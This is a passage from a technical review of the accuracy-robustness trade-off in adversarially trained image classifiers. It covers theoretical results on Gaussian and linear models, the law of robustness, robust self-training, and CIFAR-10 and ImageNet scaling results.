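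The formula makes almost no assumptions about the data, but it does not by itself establish any of the three kinds of trade-off. It gives the best possible robust accuracy, but a trade-off also depends on how much standard accuracy the most robust classifier loses. If the lowest possible error under attack is zero, there is no intrinsic loss, because a classifier that makes no errors under attack also makes none without an attack. If that error is above zero, there may or may not be an intrinsic loss.

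Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the lowest possible error for real images, using 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Under the ℓ∞ norm, with brightness running from 0 to 1, the lowest possible error on CIFAR-10 was zero up to a budget of about 0.2. The usual budget is 0.031, and defences at the time had worked only up to about 0.1. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the lowest possible error was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, which lets an attacker turn any image uniform grey.

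Under the ℓ2 norm, the minimum possible error rose above zero as the budget grew. Adversarially trained networks made more errors than this minimum, and the gap widened with the budget, so many of their errors on the images tested were avoidable, at least in principle. Adversarial training no longer converged beyond budgets of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

This is limited evidence against an intrinsic loss at the usual budgets. The calculation covers a sample of images from two classes, and a larger sample could contain closer pairs. A classifier could also reach zero error on a fixed sample by memorising it, which would not help it classify new images. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derived further limits of this kind, including some that depend on the geometry of high-dimensional data.

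### Gaussian classes: the shape of the attack and the size of the classes

Conflict does not require anything as contrived as a strong feature that is wrong exactly 5% of the time. Bhagoji and colleagues also solved the case in which each class is a single Gaussian cloud of points, with opposite means μ and −μ. If the classes are equally common, every feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the features are independent within each class, the best robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ norm is

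$$\Phi\Big(\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \max(|\mu_i|-\varepsilon,\,0)^2}\Big),$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The attacker can cancel up to ε of each feature's mean. Any feature whose mean is smaller than ε becomes useless, and the most robust classifier ignores it.

For example, take one feature with a mean of 2y and 100 features with a mean of 0.2y, and set the budget to 0.2:

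| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate: weights every feature by its mean | 99.8% | 89.8% |
| Most robust: uses only the strong feature | 97.7% | 96.4% |

This is the same mechanism as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with a milder loss.

Under the ℓ2 norm, accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. The attacker's best change is along the line between the two means, which reduces every feature in the same proportion. The best robust accuracy is Φ(‖μ‖ − ε), and the same classifier is optimal at every budget. Robust accuracy still falls as the budget grows, but robustness requires no loss of standard accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from a mismatch between the norm that limits the attacker and the shape of the data.

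Equal class sizes turn out to matter as well. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, studied the same Gaussian clouds when a share π of the data belongs to the class +1 and the rest to −1. For an ℓ2 budget smaller than ‖μ‖, they proved that the most robust classifier is

$$\hat y(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big\{x^{\top}\mu\,\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|_2}\Big)-\frac{q}{2}\Big\},\qquad q=\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

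This is the most accurate classifier for a task in which each class mean has moved towards the other by ε. When the classes are equally common, q is zero and the factor in brackets does not affect the sign, so the most accurate and the most robust classifiers are the same. When one class is rarer, the closer means make each input less informative, so the robust classifier relies more on how common each class is, and its boundary moves towards the rare class.

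One of their examples has ‖μ‖ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. Applying their formulas gives these results:

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Rare class, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62% |
| Most robust | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35% |
| Always predicts the common class | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0% |

Overall accuracy drops by only 2.5 points, but the entire loss is in the rare class, where accuracy falls from 62% to 35%. Under attack, the most accurate classifier does slightly worse than one that never predicts the rare class.

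The proof by Dobriban and colleagues covers all classifiers, including nonlinear ones. Its main tool is a fact about Gaussian distributions called isoperimetry. Among all regions that contain a given share of the distribution, a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, gains the least when enlarged by ε in every direction. An attack succeeds on inputs within ε of the region where the classifier is wrong, so flat boundaries leave the fewest such inputs. It follows that for any classifier there is a linear one with at least as high standard and robust accuracy. Varying the threshold of a linear classifier therefore gives the best possible combinations of the two.

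With three classes along a line, a slight change in class sizes can make the best robust classifier drop the middle class, so accuracy can fall abruptly. If the middle region is narrower than 2ε, an attacker can push every input out of it, so keeping the region prevents no errors under attack and makes errors on the other two classes more likely. In one example, the classes hold 35%, 30% and 35% of the data, and a classifier that never gives the middle label makes fewer errors under attack than the classifier that is most accurate without an attack. Dobriban and colleagues proved these results for classifiers that divide the line into three intervals, and conjectured that no other kind does better.

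These losses are intrinsic, but the tasks differ from image recognition in important ways. Two Gaussian clouds always overlap, leaving no gap between the classes for a boundary. The formula for ℓ∞ attacks also assumes independent features, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated. Unequal class sizes cannot explain the losses measured on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of pictures in every class, but they could matter more in applications such as medical screening, where one class is usually rare.

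### Linear regression

A similar conflict arises when a model predicts a number instead of a label. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, assumed that the features are independent and Gaussian, and that the quantity to predict is a weighted sum of them plus random noise. Write θ₀ for the true weights, θ for the model's weights and σ² for the variance of the noise. The average squared error without an attack is

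$$S=\sigma^2+\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2.$$

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can move the prediction by up to ε‖θ‖. The most damaging choice is always to move it further from the correct answer, so an error of r becomes |r| + ε‖θ‖. Squaring this and averaging over the data gives the error under attack:

$$S+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|\sqrt{S}.$$

The first term is smallest when the model uses the true weights. The other two contain ‖θ‖, so smaller weights give the attacker less influence. Javanmard and colleagues proved that the best compromises all have the form θ = θ₀/(1 + γ), which shrinks the true weights by a common factor. In an example with σ = 1, ‖θ₀‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the formulas give:

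| Weights, as a share of the true ones | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 80% | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 52% (most robust) | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first gains in robustness reduce accuracy only slightly. Shrinking the weights by a fifth raises the ordinary error by 4% and lowers the error under attack by nearly 10%. Moving from there to the most robust model raises the ordinary error by a further 18% and lowers the error under attack by only another 5%.

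At least among linear models, the loss comes from the task itself rather than from adversarial training. Javanmard and colleagues proved that as the number of training examples per weight grows without limit, adversarial training with a suitably chosen budget reaches any point on the curve of best possible tradeoffs between accuracy and robustness. But the result has little bearing on photographs. In this task, every feature with a nonzero true weight affects the correct answer, so changing it changes what the model ought to predict, whereas the small pixel changes in image attacks are supposed to leave the correct label unchanged. The error also grows smoothly with the size of the attack, while a classifier's answer either changes or stays the same.

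The same analysis reproduces the effect of dataset size that Tsipras and colleagues saw in neural networks. With fewer training examples than weights, a moderate amount of adversarial training lowers the ordinary error, because shrinking the weights stops the model from fitting noise. With ten examples per weight, this benefit almost disappears, and larger training budgets raise the error. Dataset size can therefore change the size and direction of the measured effect even when an intrinsic conflict exists. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) attributes the trade-off itself to the limits of learning from finite data.

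## 2018 to 2021: the case that the loss comes from limited data and model size

The impossibility proofs concern tasks on which no single classifier can achieve both the highest possible accuracy and the highest possible robustness. Recognising objects in photographs seems different, because people do it accurately and small pixel changes rarely mislead them. From 2018, several groups argued that a classifier with both properties exists for the usual image datasets, and that adversarial training fails to find it because there are too few training images or the networks are too small. If they are right, the accuracy loss is not intrinsic to the task, and more data or larger networks should reduce it.

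### The distance between classes

Yang and colleagues tested whether such a classifier could exist by measuring how far apart the classes are. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is their largest difference at any pixel. A dataset is *r-separated* if images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, in which case an attacker with a budget below r cannot move two of them to the same point. Yang and colleagues found the nearest training image with a different label for every training image and every test image. The smallest distances, with brightness running from 0 to 1, were:

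| Dataset | Training to training | Test to training | Twice the usual budget (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.200 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget. The MNIST classes would still be far enough apart at the larger budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used. The margin is narrowest on SVHN, where the distance is 0.094 and twice the budget is 0.062. Yang and colleagues left out a few faulty images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, including duplicates with different labels.

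They then proved that separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. The proof uses the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the fastest rate at which its output can change as its input moves. Let X_i be the set of all images of class i, and define one score per class:

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\operatorname{dist}(x,X_i).$$

The classifier picks the class with the lowest score. Moving an image by some amount changes its distance to any set by at most that amount, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. For an image of class y, the score f_y is 0 and all the others are at least 2. An attack smaller than r changes each score by less than 1, so f_y is still the lowest. On CIFAR-10, where r is 0.106, an attacker with a budget of 0.031 could raise the correct class's score to at most 0.29 and lower the others to no less than 1.71.

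This classifier needs the complete set of images in each class, but a developer has only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that close pairs may exist outside the datasets but argue that they must be rare, since none appear in the test sets.

A second check of theirs exposes a larger limitation, which is that separation is no evidence that the available data are enough to find the robust classifier. When they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell to 0.125, still twice the required 0.062. By the same argument, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for the random labels too, but nobody could learn it, because the training labels carry no information about the test labels. Separation does rule out the kind of conflict in the striped example, where opposite classes touch.

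Yang and colleagues also trained networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, one reached 100% standard accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy. Standard architectures can therefore represent a function that is both accurate and robust on these images, although the network may have memorised them.

Without that advantage, adversarial training gave 99.8% accuracy on unmodified training images and 83.5% on unmodified test images. Under attack, accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.5% on test images. Ordinary training gave 100% and 93.8% on the same unmodified images. The robust network fit its training images well, even under attack, but did much worse on new ones. Dropout helped on SVHN, where it raised one TRADES network's standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and dropout made plain adversarial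 training slightly less robust.

### Why robust learning can need more data

A shortage of training images would explain this gap between training and test performance. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning, even on a task where one classifier has nearly perfect ordinary and robust accuracy.

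Their task has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and d features:

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\theta^{*},\,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \|\theta^{*}\|_2\approx\sqrt d,\qquad \sigma\approx c\,d^{1/4}.$$

Each feature has a mean of roughly 1 in size, and much larger noise when d is large. The learner does not know θ* and has to estimate it. A simple way is to multiply each training example by its label, average the results into a weight vector w, and classify a new input by the sign of w·x. With n training examples and constants c₁ and c₂, Schmidt and colleagues proved that:

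- Without an attack, n = 1 is enough for an error of at most 1%.
- Under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of up to 1/4, averaging about c₁ε²√d examples is enough for the same error. For very small budgets, one example is still enough.
- With fewer than c₂ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an average robust error of almost one half.

For example, suppose the data has 10,000 features with means of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A weight vector from one training example gives more than 99.9% standard accuracy because the errors in the individual weights, though large, mostly cancel in the sum. If an attacker shifts each feature by up to 0.25 against the sign of its weight, the effects of the shifts add up instead, and accuracy falls to about half. Averaging four examples raises accuracy under this attack above 99.9%. With 100 million features and a noise level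 of 50, one example is still enough to exceed 99.9% without an attack, but about 120 must be averaged to do so under attack.

The limit on all algorithms comes from the learner's uncertainty about θ*. Suppose θ* is drawn at random from a standard Gaussian. After n examples, the learner's best estimate is a vector z, and given what the learner knows, new inputs from the two classes follow Gaussians centred on z and −z. If n is small, every entry of z is smaller than ε in magnitude, so the attacker can shift both Gaussians to the origin, where they are identical. Someone who knew θ* could still tell the classes apart. The conflict therefore disappears with enough data, unlike the one in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues.

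This explains low robust accuracy better than it explains a loss of standard accuracy. In the Gaussian task, the averaging classifier is accurate long before it is robust, and more examples improve both standard and robust accuracy. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) generalised the task. If ordinary learning needs n₀ examples, robust learning needs roughly ε²√(d/n₀) times as many, where d is the number of features and ε is the perturbation budget. This factor is above 1 only if d exceeds n₀/ε⁴, which requires many more features than examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so with a budget of 0.25 and feature means of 1, the formula would give a gap only if about a dozen images were enough for ordinary learning. The same mechanism may operate in photographs, but this formula can't be used to estimate its effect there.

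The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with its class only slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples under attack. A classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. After Schmidt and colleagues added such a thresholding layer to networks for MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, the networks needed far fewer training images to become robust. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

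In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) later built tasks in which robust classification needs exponentially more data than ordinary classification, and a lack of data can reduce standard accuracy as well. Each input has d − 1 large features, which are +1 or −1 at random, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. One further feature is tiny, but its sign always equals the label, so an ordinary classifier that reads the sign is always right. An attacker can erase the tiny feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function. That takes about as many examples as there are combinations of the large features, which is about a billion for 30 large features. A classifier that ignores the tiny feature to gain robustness has to guess on any combination it has not seen, even without an attack.

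This is a worst case because real labels are not arbitrary functions, but CIFAR-10 has a milder version of the same structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving only about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on the remainder still classified about 85% of test images correctly. Small perturbations can overwrite such faint patterns. Using only the 16 directions with the most variance, which are much harder to overwrite, gave about 43% test accuracy.

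### How correct extra data can raise standard error

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues studied the loss of standard accuracy in linear regression without noise, where the correct output is always y = θ*·x and the perturbations never change it. The true weights θ* have no error with or without an attack, but training on correctly labelled perturbed examples can still make a model worse on ordinary inputs.

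A case with three features shows how. Let the true weights be (1, 0, 1), and let the only training example be (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Many weight vectors fit this example. The learner uses the one with the smallest norm, as gradient descent does in linear regression when it starts from zero. That vector is (0, 0, 1), which gets only the first weight wrong.

Adding the perturbed example (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1, changes the smallest weights that fit both examples to (½, ½, 1). (The perturbation is unrealistically large to keep the numbers simple.) This moves the first weight halfway to its true value but moves the second away from its true value.

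Whether this helps depends on the inputs that the model will meet. If the features are uncorrelated, with average squares λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, the standard error of a weight vector θ is

$$\sum_i \lambda_i(\theta_i-\theta^{*}_i)^2.$$

With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the extra example raises the standard error from 1 to 2.75, because the second feature is usually large and its weight is now wrong. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the same example lowers the error from 1 to 0.5.

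The general result has the same structure. Let v be the part of the true weights that the extra data add to the model, w the part that is still missing, and Σ the matrix of average products of the features. The fall in standard error is then

$$L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{ordinary}})-L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{augmented}})=v^{\top}\Sigma v+2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v.$$

The first term is never negative and is the benefit of fitting more data. The second can be negative and larger in magnitude. In the example with λ₂ = 10, the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, which sum to −1.75, so the error rises by 1.75. The harm cannot occur if all features are uncorrelated and equally large on average, or if the data determine every weight, which makes w zero. The loss therefore comes from having too few examples to determine the weights, combined with a bias toward small weights that does not match the data.

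The argument carries over to neural networks only to the extent that training similarly prefers simple functions, since the networks are not linear and adversarial training does not choose the smallest weights. Raghunathan and colleagues offer some evidence from CIFAR-10, where the extra standard error from adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images. They suggested that the extra error might vanish with unlimited data.

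Tsipras and colleagues had seen almost the reverse when they trained on subsets of the data, with adversarial training improving accuracy when there were few images and reducing it when there were many. Both trends can occur in the same setting. Raghunathan and colleagues cite concurrent work by Min, Chen and Karbasi, who analysed a simple model in which the accuracy loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks. In the same model, the loss never disappears if the perturbations are strong enough to change the correct answer. Experiments with at most 50,000 labelled images can't show what happens to the loss as the amount of data grows without limit.

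### Robust self-training

If the harm comes from not knowing which inputs are common, unlabelled images should help, because they provide that information. Robust self-training uses them in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to assign labels, called pseudo-labels, to a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Run adversarial training on both sets together.

The pseudo-labels keep the robust model close to the accurate one on typical inputs. In the three-feature example, the method finds the weights that fit both training examples and differ as little as possible from the ordinary model on typical inputs. With λ₂ = 10, these weights are (10/11, 1/11, 1). Their standard error is 0.09, compared with 1 for ordinary training and 2.75 for training on both examples without unlabelled data.

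Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the ordinary model, and its robust error equals its standard error. Among the weights that satisfy its constraints, the method selects those nearest to the ordinary model, with distance measured by the error on typical inputs. The true weights also satisfy these constraints, so this step can reduce the model's distance from them but never increase it.

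Carmon and colleagues had introduced the method a year earlier as a way to raise robust accuracy. They proved that in the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues, the additional examples need no labels. For CIFAR-10 they added 500,000 unlabelled images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 itself came from, using a classifier to pick images that resembled the ten classes. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same images and measured both kinds of accuracy, at a budget of 8 levels out of 255:

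| Training | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, projected gradient descent | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Both robust methods improved on both measures, so at least part of the earlier loss was avoidable with the same network and budget. The fair comparison for the last two rows is ordinary self-training, which also benefits from the new images. Measured against it, the loss fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 for projected gradient descent training and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES. Under the theorem's assumptions there would be no loss, so at least one of them fails for this network. Raghunathan and colleagues left open whether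 enough unlabelled data would remove the remaining loss.

Carmon and colleagues used SVHN to test how much the missing labels matter. With 73,000 labelled images and a budget of 4 levels, standard accuracy was 94.7% and robust accuracy was 75.3%. Adding 531,000 images without labels raised these to 97.1% and 86.0%. Using the true labels for those images gave 97.5% and 86.4%, so almost all of the gain came from the images rather than their labels. Returns diminished on CIFAR-10, where the first 100,000 unlabelled images gave roughly half the benefit of all 500,000.

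### The law of robustness

A network may also be too small to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on the size of any model that fits noisy data smoothly. Suppose that a model f with p parameters is trained on n examples with d features each. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known. If the model's mean squared error on the training data is below σ² by a margin m, then with high probability

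$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{m}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant and the symbol ≳ hides constants and logarithmic factors. About n parameters are usually enough to fit n labels. But a model of that size must have a Lipschitz constant of order √d, which for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image is 28. To keep the constant from growing with d, the model needs on the order of nd parameters.

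The proof uses isoperimetry, which here means that a smooth function of many random features is almost constant. If f has Lipschitz constant L, the chance that f(x) differs from its average by a fixed amount is at most about exp(−d/L²). Suppose each label is randomly +1 or −1. The average of f cannot be close to both values, so for at least one of them, the chance that f fits a given example well is also at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that a fixed f fits all n examples is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). Ignoring logarithmic factors, a model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. For any of them to have a realistic chance of fitting the data, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

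When L is constant, this limit is close to the best possible. A model can store every training input with its label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and place a smooth bump of the right height at each input. This works for typical high-dimensional data because the inputs are far enough apart. Such a model is little more than a lookup table, so a model can satisfy the law and still be useless on new inputs.

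In a discussion they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so they replaced the number of pixels with an effective dimension of 15 to 150. The law then requires 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, similar reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robust networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. The estimate of effective dimension alone spans a factor of ten, so the rough agreement on MNIST is weak support for the law.

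Several assumptions separate the theorem from image classifiers:

- **Label noise.** Without it, a small and smooth function might fit the data perfectly. Image labels are mostly correct, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest counting the hardest few per cent of images as noise. A developer could also avoid the limit by stopping training before the model fits the noise.
- **Smoothness everywhere.** The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere, but robust accuracy depends only on what happens near real images.
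- **The distribution of the inputs.** Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the isoperimetry assumption and could prove only a limit of order √(n/p), without the factor d. A constant slope then requires only about n parameters.
- **The size of the weights.** The proof needs a bound on them. For networks with two layers, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes that condition at the price of one logarithmic factor. With three layers, the condition is necessary.

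The original law also concerns numerical predictions. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for classifiers that uses the average distance to the decision boundary instead of the slope. This version again implies that a model with about as many parameters as training examples cannot be robust if it fits them all. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) extends the original law to several other kinds of data, including examples that depend on one another. Peter also points to models in which adding parameters never improves robustness.

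Model size does not appear to have been the main obstacle to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues' networks fitted most of their training images even under attack. Prach and Lampert trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set robustly, at budgets well above the usual one, but still did poorly on test images. They concluded that data was a tighter limit than model size, but expected larger networks to help once there were far more images. That expectation is consistent with the law, under which the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit grows in proportion to the number of training examples.

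## 2019 to 2026: what more data, compute and scale did to the loss

If adversarially trained networks lose accuracy because they have too few images to learn from, adding images should reduce the loss. CIFAR-10 offers the longest test of this prediction, because researchers have kept the same test images and the same ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels out of 255 throughout. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each model's standard accuracy and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and lowers the second figure when someone finds a stronger attack. These are some of its entries:

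| Year | Images added to CIFAR-10's own training set | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Unlabelled photographs, with a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
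| – | None, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |

Between the 2018 and 2024 entries, robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points and standard accuracy by 6.5. Robustness therefore did not require most of the loss in standard accuracy seen in the first robust networks.

### Real images, then generated ones

The 2019 entry is the robust self-training model of Carmon and colleagues. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), from the same month, similarly reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images would have.

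*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) allows a cleaner comparison, because RobustBench lists its largest network both with and without the extra photographs. The photographs raised standard accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. Doubling their number to a million did not improve robustness further, probably because the added photographs were less likely to show one of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

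Generated images removed that limit. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and can then produce new ones from pure noise. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a more recent diffusion model than earlier work had. It reached 70.69% robust accuracy without outside photographs, 4.58 points above the previous best.

This success complicates the finite-data explanation. The diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10's own training images, so its output contained no new observations of cats or ships. Because a better procedure reduced the accuracy loss with the same real data, that part of the loss came from adversarial training making poor use of its images rather than from having too few.

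In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied the share of generated images used to train a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. With only the original images, it reached 77.2% standard accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy under a 40-step projected gradient descent attack. With 90% generated images, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. Generated images alone did almost as well. Vision transformers overfit small datasets badly, so the gain is probably larger than it would be for other networks.

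Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, used a diffusion model's internal representations as well as its generated images. During adversarial training, they pushed the classifier's representation of each attacked image towards the diffusion model's representation of the same image. On a wide network without generated images, this raised standard accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% and robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. With 50 million generated images and a vision transformer, the gains were smaller, from 94.35% to 95.13% in standard accuracy and from 71.31% to 72.03% in robust accuracy, so matching representations and adding generated images seem to correct some of the same weakness.

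With this much data, raising the TRADES weight on robustness within the range of 2 to 6 gained almost no robust accuracy. In the 2019 experiments, a heavier weight had raised robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight from 3 to 6, standard accuracy fell from 94.35% to 93.07% and robust accuracy fell too, from 71.31% to 70.69%. Lowering it from 3 to 2 raised standard accuracy to 95.21% and reduced robust accuracy by only 0.09 points.

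### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far more data and larger networks could take CIFAR-10. They trained wide networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images. They then fitted formulas to the resulting losses. For generated images of perfect quality, the main formula is

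$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. L is the TRADES loss on test images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but nothing in the formula shrinks E. Training on less realistic images raises that floor.

The fit implied that N and D should grow at roughly the same rate, and that the leading model of 2023 was too large for its training set. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network on more images. With 79 million parameters, it reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about a percentage point more than the earlier model with 267 million. Their largest run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and produced the 2024 entry in the table.

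The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. This prediction extrapolates to about a billion times the computation of the largest run, and it assumes wide networks trained in the current way. A second version of the formula gave a somewhat higher floor (0.52 instead of 0.48). The prediction is better evidence that scaling the current method would take an impractical amount of computation than that 90% is a real limit.

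Certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a proof rules out any successful attack, also appears to rise slowly with more data. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in limits on how fast their outputs can change, cites measurements by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 points. At that rate, each further 5-point gain needs twice as many additional images as the one before.

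To test whether people would do better, Bartoldson and colleagues then showed three members of their own team the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong. The three averaged about 64% accuracy on these images and about 25 points more on the unmodified versions. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

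The agreement is striking, but the human score is a rough estimate. It comes from only three colleagues, and they saw the unmodified pictures second, which may have made those pictures easier. The attack was designed to fool the network rather than people, so an attack aimed at people might lower their score further.

More importantly, some attacked images no longer show the labelled object. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because too few judges could recognise the labelled object. Some of these were merely unclear, but for 39% of them, most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer as the network. A budget of 8 levels can therefore sometimes change what such a small picture appears to show, although most arguments about the trade-off assume that it cannot.

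Excluding invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy only to 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people, so those images do not account for most of its failures. A ceiling on robust accuracy does not by itself imply a loss of standard accuracy.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4 levels, better network designs account for some of the progress. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes new tests of RobustBench models on the same 1,000 images. A wide ResNet from 2020 scored 70.5% without an attack and 40.0% under AutoAttack. A network of the same design and size from 2024 scored 69.6% and 42.4%, differences small enough to be partly chance. A newer transformer design, also from 2024, scored 79.1% and 53.1%.

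The largest gains came from much bigger training sets. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, made training on them practical by splitting it into two stages. The network first trained on shrunken images with weak attacks of one or two steps, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. They estimated that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute. Images collected from the web have captions instead of class labels, so the team trained the network to match each attacked image to a numerical representation of its caption.

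The table gives some of their results, with robust accuracy measured by a 20-step attack. The three vision transformers are called Base, Large and Huge.

| Network | Training images | Operations (10¹⁹) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | ImageNet | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | ImageNet | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
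| Large | With 13 million more | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | With 13 million more, longer training | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Huge | With 13 million more, longer training | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Huge | With 1.3 billion more, longer training | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet alone, moving from the Large network to the Huge one added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy, but with the larger dataset it added 2.2. This fits Prach and Lampert's expectation that larger networks help once there are far more images. The variety of the images also mattered. The Large network gained 1.0 point of standard accuracy and 1.4 points of robust accuracy from the larger dataset even when it saw no more images in total during training.

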